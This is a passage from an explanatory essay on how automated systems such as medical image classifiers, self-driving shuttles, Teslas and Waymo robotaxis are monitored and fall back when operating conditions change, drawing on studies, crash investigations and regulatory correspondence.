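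In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict outcomes for head and neck cancer patients from CT scans, then tested them on scans made with different machine settings. One change in exposure time cut a model's score for ranking patients by risk from 0.89 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A change in slice thickness barely affected another model's score. Across 16 such comparisons, the harm a change did correlated only weakly with how well their best detector detected it (0.26, or 0.05 by rank). Even that detector was not much better than chance, and each test set had only 100 patients, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation.

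Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a case in which the alarm was certain to be pointless. Their chest X-ray classifiers turn 1,024 internal values into 18 outputs by multiplying them by a matrix $W$. Seven of the outputs are effectively switched off, which leaves 1,013 independent directions in which the internal values can move without affecting any output. For a change $\delta$ in such a direction,

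$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b$$

where $h$ stands for the internal values and $b$ is a constant. The researchers shifted the internal values in this way six times. A monitor of those values raised the alarm every time, and a monitor of the outputs never did. Nobody would meet such a shift in a hospital, but the two monitors also disagreed about 30 ordinary alterations such as blur and rotation, with alarm rates of 97% and 52%. The average change in the output probabilities was the best predictor of how much the accuracy of those probabilities would suffer. Neither classifier had met the researchers' own minimum standard on this dataset, so the result is about monitoring methods and not about clinical safety.

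Good evidence also supports out-of-distribution detection, mostly for gross mismatches. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray model that was given an X-ray of a foot. The model output "No finding", but the out-of-distribution check rejected the image. On a set of brain scans in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), several detectors identified scans from a different scanner almost perfectly, while others did no better than chance. A good detector of that kind might enforce LumineticsCore's camera limit, which clinic staff now have to enforce. But the choice of detector needs to be tested on the data at hand. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across seventeen domains and found that the one with the best average result failed badly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

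### Monitors that examine the answer

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging medical result in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. They studied software that a Texas cancer centre already used to outline the liver in CT scans. The software consists of five versions of one model, trained on different portions of the data. The researchers measured how closely the five outlines agreed, to within 2 mm, and flagged scans where the outlines differed too much.

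Doctors judged that 18 of 500 outlines needed major correction. The monitor caught all 18, while the energy score, a standard out-of-distribution measure, caught 4. Bennett and colleagues also call their method out-of-distribution detection, but Dario and colleagues' scheme would class it as an out-of-model-scope monitor because it examines the model's output. This loose naming accounts for some of the apparent disagreement about whether out-of-distribution detection works.

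The monitor also raised roughly 68 false alarms, nearly four for each real failure. That is tolerable when an alarm only means that a doctor has to recheck an outline. The sample of 18 failures is also small. A monitor that misses 15% of failures in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. Setting the alarm threshold also required a separate group of 400 patients, in which a radiologist had labelled 52 failures, and the researchers warn that a hospital may have to repeat this work whenever it updates the model.

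*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well different measures of distance from the reference data reveal bad outlines of the prostate in MRI scans. It scores each distance by how far its ranking of patients falls short of a perfect one, so zero is best. Within hospitals, a distance based on the whole image scored 7.3, one that concentrated on the part of the image inside the outline scored 3.0, and one based only on the outline's shape scored 2.8. For the hippocampus, a structure in the brain, the whole-image distance did almost as well as the one that used the outline.

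The usual way of testing a monitor, which pools patients from all hospitals, can be misleading. In this study, average overlap with the correct outline ranged from 18% to 89% across hospitals. With differences that large, a monitor can score well on pooled patients by separating easy hospitals from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good outline from a bad one within any single hospital. To decide which of today's scans to recheck, a hospital needs the within-hospital result.

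Checking the answer can also fail, because a wrong answer can look normal. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) states that this happens when a model that predicts the result of an action responds too weakly to a change in that action. Its prediction stays close to a familiar one while the real outcome moves away, so the monitor accepts a prediction that is badly wrong. A shuttle whose model underestimated the effect of braking on ice could fail like this, since its predicted stopping point would look like any other.

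### What conformal prediction guarantees

Most of these monitors offer no guarantee about how often they will be wrong. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer, under an assumption that matters a great deal here.

The common version works as follows. Engineers take $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on and give each a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct answer. They sort the scores and choose a threshold $\tau$ near the top. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than $\tau$. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, $\tau$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the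 lowest 90. In general, for a target of $1 - \alpha$,

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The result holds for any model, even a bad one, although a bad model's sets will be large.

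Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new case could have swapped places with any of the calibration examples without making a difference. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, even if the system stays within its validated conditions. Suppose a shuttle's prediction sets contain the right answer 95% of the time in clear weather and 45% of the time in rain. If it rains for 10% of the hours, the overall figure is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, which matches the guaranteed 90%. If it rains for half the hours, the figure falls to 0.70. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates the same effect by changing only the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

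Prediction sets can contain the right answer far less often than intended when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines models of tabular data before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. In validation, they did so between 84% and 99.9% of the time. In the later tests, the range was 12% to 100%, and the validation results did not predict which models would do badly.

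Engineers can restore coverage after conditions change, but the prediction sets become less precise. In the COVID-19 study, a method that keeps adjusting the threshold restored overall coverage by making the sets much less informative. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee for shifts of limited size, using unlabelled data from the new setting, but its sets also grow. A set that lists every possible answer has 100% coverage, but a shuttle cannot steer by a set that contains both "pedestrian" and "empty road". Engineers can also recalibrate with labelled examples from the new conditions, though not in the seconds after rain turns to snow.

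Even without a shift, the guarantee does not cover how a monitor would use it. A natural rule is to let the system act when the set contains one answer and to call for help when it contains more. Suppose that in 80 of 100 cases the set contains a single answer, which is wrong in 10 of them, and that in the other 20 the set contains several answers, including the right one. The sets contain the right answer in 90% of all cases, as guaranteed, but the system is wrong in 12.5% of the 80 cases in which it acts.

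### Changes that no single input reveals

When a school opened beside the shuttle's route, more children crossed, but each child was an ordinary input. A monitor that examines one image at a time would therefore have missed the change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends cumulative sums for detecting such gradual changes in radiology. The method adds up small departures from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

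Suppose the shuttle sees 100 crossings a day and its operator expects children to make two of them. Each day a program subtracts five from the number of crossings by children and adds the result to a running total, which cannot drop below zero. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. If the count settles at seven a day, the alarm comes on the eleventh day, although no single day looks unusual. If the count jumps to 30, the alarm comes on the first day. This method is useful for deciding whether the old test results still apply, but it is far too slow to stop a vehicle in the snow.

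An engineer still has to interpret an alarm of this kind. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a website whose records show a sudden drop in visits by younger users. The right response is to wait if the cause is an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers, retrain the model if it is a competitor's sale, and repair the data if they are faulty. The alarm looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs other information, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to tell them apart.

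Evidence about how monitors perform in daily use is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The liver study is among the more realistic, but it applied its monitors to stored scans, so it does not show whether busy radiologists would have acted on the alarms.

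## What the system does when its conditions no longer hold

A monitor can report that snow has started, but something else has to get the shuttle to safety. Premise 4 of the argument for conditional authority is that something safer is ready to take over. "Safer" means safer than carrying on, and sometimes carrying on is the better choice. For example, a shuttle that drives badly in snow should still clear a level crossing before it stops.

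The comparison also depends on how often the alarm is right. Suppose that an error by the system does 10 units of harm, and that the fallback does $c$ units every time it operates, even after a false alarm. If a share $q$ of alarms are justified, responding to them reduces harm only when

$$10q > c$$

In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the detector was wrong on 38% of the images rejected by the out-of-model-scope monitor and 21% of those rejected by the out-of-distribution monitor. If the fallback has a penalty of 1 unit, because the aircraft can ignore one image and use another instrument, acting on both monitors makes sense. If the penalty is 3 units, because the crew has to abandon the landing, only the out-of-model-scope monitor is accurate enough to act on. Engineers therefore can't choose a sensible alarm threshold until they know which fallback the alarm will trigger.

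### Refusing to start, warning and handing over

The simplest response is to refuse to start. The operator has to know about the snow before the trip, from a forecast or a check at the depot, and the passengers need another way to travel. If they drive themselves to the hospital through the snow, the refusal may not have made anyone safer. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, on this problem. He accepts keeping robotaxis away from some major events as a short-term measure, but points out that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night.

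The system keeps driving after it issues a warning. The warning helps only if a person is already supervising, can see or do something the system can't, and hasn't had so many false alarms that they ignore this one.

To hand over control, an automated driving system needs a person who is awake, in position and able to drive. It must also keep driving until that person is ready, even in the conditions that prompted the handover. This is easy when the car is approaching the end of a mapped motorway, because the system can request the handover a kilometre early, but if low sun has just blinded the only camera, the requirement is almost contradictory because the system has to keep driving without the camera it needs to do so.

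### Carrying on with less

A vehicle can leave its operational design domain because one of its own components degrades, even if nothing on the road has changed. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Ian Colwell and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a vehicle keep a working copy of its domain and shrink it when this happens. The smaller version is called the restricted operational domain. Suppose the shuttle loses the radar on one side, and its software removes turns across oncoming traffic from the domain and lowers the speed limit. If the shuttle is on a straight road, it can continue slowly to the next stop. If it is about to make such a turn, it is already outside its domain and needs some other response.

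This is safer than carrying on as before only if someone has tested the shuttle in its reduced state. With eight components that can each fail, there are 255 combinations with at least one fault. Developers can group them, for instance by treating any radar fault as the loss of all radars, but they lose some of the capability the method is meant to preserve.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system while a much simpler one stands by. A decision module switches between them. Engineers can't fully verify the complex controller, so they verify the simple one and the switch. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

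The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. For a shuttle whose simple controller does nothing but brake, the distance $d$ to an obstacle must satisfy

$$d > v\,\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\Delta$ is the delay in switching and the other symbols are those of the braking formula used earlier. At 20 km/h with a half-second delay, the shuttle has to switch at least 6.7 m away on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1 it needs 18.5 m. A module set for wet roads would switch far too late on ice, so the same exit that makes the simple controller necessary can invalidate the calculation behind it. The simple controller also has to be independent of whatever failed. Emergency braking that relies on the blinded camera adds nothing.

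### Where to stop

J3016 allows a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition either by stopping in its own lane or by leaving traffic. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the concept should include a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. He has been pressing for this change to J3016 for four years.

A stationary vehicle keeps creating risk until someone moves it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of a harmful crash is 2 in a million for each minute a shuttle stands in a traffic lane and 10 in a million for each minute it crawls through snow. Driving 300 m to a bay at 10 km/h takes 1.8 minutes, so the drive carries a risk of 18 in a million. If a technician needs 40 minutes to collect the shuttle from the lane, stopping at once carries a risk of 80 in a million, so the shuttle should continue to the bay. If the technician needs only five minutes, the risk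 of stopping is 10 in a million, and the shuttle should stop where it is.

The best place to stop therefore depends on the recovery staff as well as the road. To reach a good place, the shuttle may have to drive a short distance outside its operational design domain, and the town should state in the permit whether the shuttle may do so.

### The time budget

A handover uses up road. Let $t_d$ be the time needed to detect the exit, $t_a$ the delay before the alert, and $t_h$ the time a person takes to respond. If the person then brakes to a standstill at a deceleration of $a$, the distance covered is

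$$d = v\,(t_d + t_a + t_h) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a vehicle travels 210 metres if the system takes 2 seconds to detect that it has left its operational design domain and the driver takes 5 seconds to take over, even if the alert is immediate. Braking firmly to a stop at 5 metres per second squared takes another 90 metres. The table varies only the response time.

| Who brakes | Seconds before braking | Metres before braking | Metres to a standstill |
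| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system, as soon as it detects the exit | 2 | 60 | 150 |
| A person who responds in 2.7 seconds | 4.7 | 141 | 231 |
| A person who responds in 5 seconds | 7 | 210 | 300 |
| A person who responds in 10 seconds | 12 | 360 | 450 |
| A person who responds in 25 seconds | 27 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose fog hides a stationary lorry until it is 100 m away, and nothing detects a problema before then. Every distance in the last column exceeds 100 m. If 7 seconds pass before braking begins, a car can stop in time only from about 44 km/h or less. The system therefore has to respond to the fog itself, well before the lorry is visible.

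Researchers have measured response times mostly in driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

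The mean takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the ones who fail to take over in time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control at motorway speed when nothing was wrong, and their times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Much of that spread probably arose because the drivers could take their time. But a driver who gets a calm request in fog may not know that it is urgent.

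Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared warnings given 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers with less time acted sooner but less well, braking more and glancing in their mirrors less often. A short response time can therefore indicate a hurried response.

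Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads, the car keeps driving after it issues a transition demand, which gives a slow driver time to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began, and comes to a stop. For a planned event such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there.

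The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At the higher speed, a car covers 361 m in 10 seconds. During the manoeuvre, it should not normally brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes at least another 163 m. The car therefore needs more than half a kilometre of road that it can still drive competently. The regulation lets the manoeuvre start at once after a severe failure, when the car may not have those 10 seconds. The manoeuvre's main strength is that it stops the car even if the driver never responds.

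### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall, because it depends on valid airspeed. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

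The computers detected the disagreement between airspeed readings almost immediately and handed control to the crew at once. The crew had some time to respond, since a continuous stall warning did not begin until about 45 seconds later. An aircraft in level cruise needs little correction if the crew holds a suitable pitch and thrust, which they can do without an airspeed reading. Crews on other flights had met the same fault and flown on safely.

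The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, concluded in its 2012 report that the pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The cockpit also didn't clearly display the disagreement the computers had identified, so the crew knew the autopilot was off before they could know why. Later the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept the sensor data, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

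The false readings lasted about a minute at most. A simple controller, similar to the backup in Simplex, might well have kept the aircraft safe by holding the last good pitch and thrust for that minute, though it would have had to cope with turbulence and would have needed its own verification. A person is a safer fallback only if they have practised the situation in which the handover occurs, and pilots get little chance to practise when automation flies nearly all of the cruise.

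### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the driver should already be watching the road and in principle no handover is needed. But the driver also needs to know when the cameras can't see. When low sun blinds a camera, a driver with the visor down may still see the road well and so have no reason to intervene.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating this problem in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's software allegedly fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA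 had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers only 30 metres between an alert one second before impact and the impact itself, but it needs 90 metres to stop even if the driver brakes without delay.

Tesla began developing an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The company does not suggest that the update would have prevented those three, or that it would have made any difference in the other six.

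The nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the roughly 3.2 million vehicles under investigation have driven in fog or glare with the system on. Nor does anyone outside Tesla know how human drivers would have fared on the same roads. The true count could also be higher, since Tesla told investigators about gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA opened the new stage of the investigation, it added six more recent incidents to examine and said its concerns extended to the updated software as well as the original.

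On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes, for each type and severity of poor visibility, to recognise the problem after the obscurity first comes into view. It also asked for the time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

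NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and it requests any tests of the effect on drivers. The question is justified because the takeover studies found that people respond faster to a sound than to a purely visual request. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many false alarms. The agency separately asks how the company reduced false detections and false braking, and whether the system missed more real hazards as a result.

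The letter also quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the system "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believes this claim has no reason to expect the system to leave the conditions it was designed for.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, the public record shows no recall and no closing of the engineering analysis, so the analysis appears to be open and the defect is still only alleged.

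### San Francisco's dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing, and sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

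Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when its cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers came late, and some cars waited for them at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

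Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes cars caught in ordinary traffic, so not all the stops involved dark signals. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, later wrote of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports Waymo's explanation that some cars stopped more than once.

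According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. Waymo told the city that about 70 remote operators served some 3,000 cars nationwide. A company spokesperson told KQED that the outage led to 62 manual retrievals by Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks. First responders had to move two cars.

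Each car may have stayed within its operational design domain. Waymo had designed the cars to handle dark traffic signals, and they crossed thousands of them. But the design also assumed that a person would answer promptly, and that assumption failed. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

That explains the delayed answers, but a car's design determines where it waits for one. Smith argues that a system is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. On that view, some of Waymo's cars had no adequate fallback of their own that evening.

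### When a whole fleet exits at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail for 800. In an invented example, each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing remote help in any given minute, so average demand is 8 requests a minute. Ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If the cars' difficulties are unrelated, demand will exceed 20 in only about one minute in 10,000, so the operator could reasonably think it has plenty of staff.

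Now a power cut raises the chance to 4% for every moving car. Demand jumps to 32 requests a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 300 cars are standing still and 500 are moving:

$$500 \times 0.04 = 20$$

Demand has risen fourfold, but each car that requests help now waits 15 minutes instead of seconds. A threshold like this would explain why Waymo's cars kept driving all afternoon and then stopped in large numbers within an hour.

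Real streets are worse than this model because stationary cars get in the way. Smith noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars before the rest can move. Pulling over also gets harder when many vehicles do it at once. One shuttle can use the bay by the station, but if 20 head for it, 19 will have to stop somewhere else.

The same failure can disable both the traffic signals and the fallback. Waymo's own facilities lost power that day, so the company had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. Smith also points out that no remote worker could have helped if the outage had taken down wireless communications. An operator that relies on remote help should therefore treat a working connection and a short queue for assistance as operating conditions, and set limits on them as explicit as its limits on rain.

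Waymo has since changed both the cars and the operation. Its filing describes internal alerts for surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. In the model, halving the request rate from 4% to 2% cuts demand to 16 requests a minute and eliminates the lasting queue without adding workers. However, cars then cross more dark intersections without human confirmation, in the same conditions where Waymo once thought it prudent. Whether this is safer depends on how often the checks caught mistakes, a figure Waymo has not published.

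City officials were not satisfied. At a March 2026 hearing, Waymo would not say how many staff it had added for surges or commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, KQED reports. A state law requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, has told robotaxi companies that failing to respond properly at emergency scenes is a "functional insufficiency" and that such scenes are not rare edge cases, according to Axios.

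A similar problem occurred on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came into San Francisco for the fireworks and Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for public-safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help the cars handle a crowd, so each kind of event that takes many cars outside their operating conditions at once may need its own plan. Lurie asked for proof that the companies can handle large incidents, whether planned for or not.

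*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there on 18 November after several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that four days later, with heavy rain and unusually high tides forecast, the mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause from the next day, before the storm. Pausing in advance avoids the queue and the search for somewhere to park, but it works only for conditions that someone can forecast, and nobody had forecast the substation fire.

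## Whether the limits should bind the people who use the system

Premise 5 of the argument for conditional authority is that the limits bind the people who use the system. Waymo could pause its San Francisco service before the storm because it operates all of its own cars. But a company that has sold a car does not control when the owner switches a feature on, and the maker of a medical device is not in the clinic when staff use it.

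The weakest way to bind users is an instruction, such as the line on LumineticsCore's label that restricts it to adults aged 22 or over. An instruction works only if users know about it and follow it. A technical block prevents the system from starting or continuing outside its limits, whatever the user wants, but the machine has to detect when a limit has been reached. The law can also make the limits a condition of the maker's or operator's permission, as the town does with the shuttle. A company that breaks such a condition can lose that permission, so it has a reason to build the technical block itself.

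### Williston, and a limit in the owner's manual

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and Brown died. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of cruise control and lane keeping, was on, and neither Brown nor the car braked.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but cannot make rules. Its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The report also names Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla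 warned against.

The owner's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, where traffic enters and exits by ramps. The highway at Williston has ordinary junctions, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic. The software restricted Autopilot based on seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not the type of road. The car already determined the road type from satellite positioning and map data, so Tesla could have added that check.

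Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, in which the car would have covered about 230 m. A driver who reacted in 2.7 seconds, the average in the takeover studies, and then braked firmly would have stopped in about 200 m. An attentive driver could therefore probably have avoided the crash, but would have needed to realise at once that the lorry would not give way.

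Tesla later changed the software so that the type of road affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Two recommendations and the replies

The NTSB made two recommendations about this gap. It asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to build in safeguards that limit Level 2 systems "to those conditions for which they were designed" (H-17-41). It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so (H-17-38).

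Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony as NTSB chairman, that five manufacturers had described steps they were taking. Tesla had told investigators that operational design limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides which operating environments are acceptable. Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, later complained to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the NTSB's recommendations after four years. She presumably meant a formal reply, since investigators already knew the company's position.

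NHTSA first replied that it had no plans to develop a verification method and would act if it found a safety defect. In a fuller letter, NHTSA (2020) called the goal complex, resource-intensive and potentially impractical. Operating conditions have many dimensions, Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change these systems overnight with a software update. US law also requires safety standards to be objective and practicable. NHTSA added that if a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot safely check its other limits on a test track.

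These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover every condition, and nobody can finish the list of attributes in an operational design domain for much the same reason. They are weaker reasons not to check a single attribute. An inspector can try to engage the system on a road with cross traffic and see whether the car allows it, and a manufacturer could supply a special mode for the test track. KQED reported in 2017 that Sumwalt thought manufacturers should be able to build such safeguards using satellite mapping.

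NHTSA asked the NTSB to close H-17-38, but both H-17-38 and H-17-41 still appear to be open. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* shows no closing date for H-17-38. It lists a September 2024 closing date next to H-17-41 and a companion recommendation, H-17-43, but the date seems to refer only to H-17-43. In April, NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA and the transport department to close several older recommendations on automated vehicles, and H-17-38 was not among them. The NTSB had rated NHTSA's response to H-17-38 as unacceptable by November 2019.

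NHTSA eventually used its power over defects, opening an investigation of Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver, but the recall did not confine Autopilot to limited-access roads. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a lawmaker called on NHTSA in September to act on misuse of both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

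### Tesla's case

J3016 gives Tesla's position some support, because it leaves the driver of a Level 2 car to decide when using a feature is appropriate. The driver's judgment may also be more reliable than a map. An almost empty highway with one farm entrance could be a safer place for Autopilot than a crowded motorway in sleet, but a block based on road type would allow Autopilot only on the motorway. The wider industry took a similar view of responsibility. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) quotes John Bozzella, head of a carmakers' association, calling the driver the most important safety feature in any vehicle.

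But J3016 does not exempt Level 2 features from having an operational design domain, and a manufacturer can leave the choice to the driver while still preventing the feature from engaging on some roads. Tesla also assumes that the driver is supervising, but the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and often do not fully understand its limits. Brown's 25 seconds are an extreme example of poor monitoring.

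Tesla also argued that Autopilot made driving safer. Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reports that the company cited a government study and promised to keep telling customers that the car did not drive itself. The study, by NHTSA, had reported that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-keeping feature. Quality Control Systems, a consultancy, later sued for the data and found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen. The study also compared cars before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using Autosteer, so it was never good evidence about Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

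### Which crashes a block would have prevented

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was travelling at 69 mph, neither the driver nor the car braked, and the trailer again sheared off the roof and killed the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again blames the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time the contributing factors include Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such limits. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) notes that this was the third fatal crash in which the NTSB had found overreliance on Autopilot.

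The second crash happened a year earlier in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Model X out of its motorway lane and into the area between the motorway and an exit ramp. The car accelerated and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. Huang did not brake or steer, and a game was open on his phone. CollisionWeek lists the probable causes as Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it, and distraction.

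A block based on road type would have switched Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach, but not at Mountain View. Ford uses a similar restriction, allowing hands-free driving only on roads it has approved. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB praises this restriction because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. But the report is about two crashes in 2024 in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, was probably using her phone, and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

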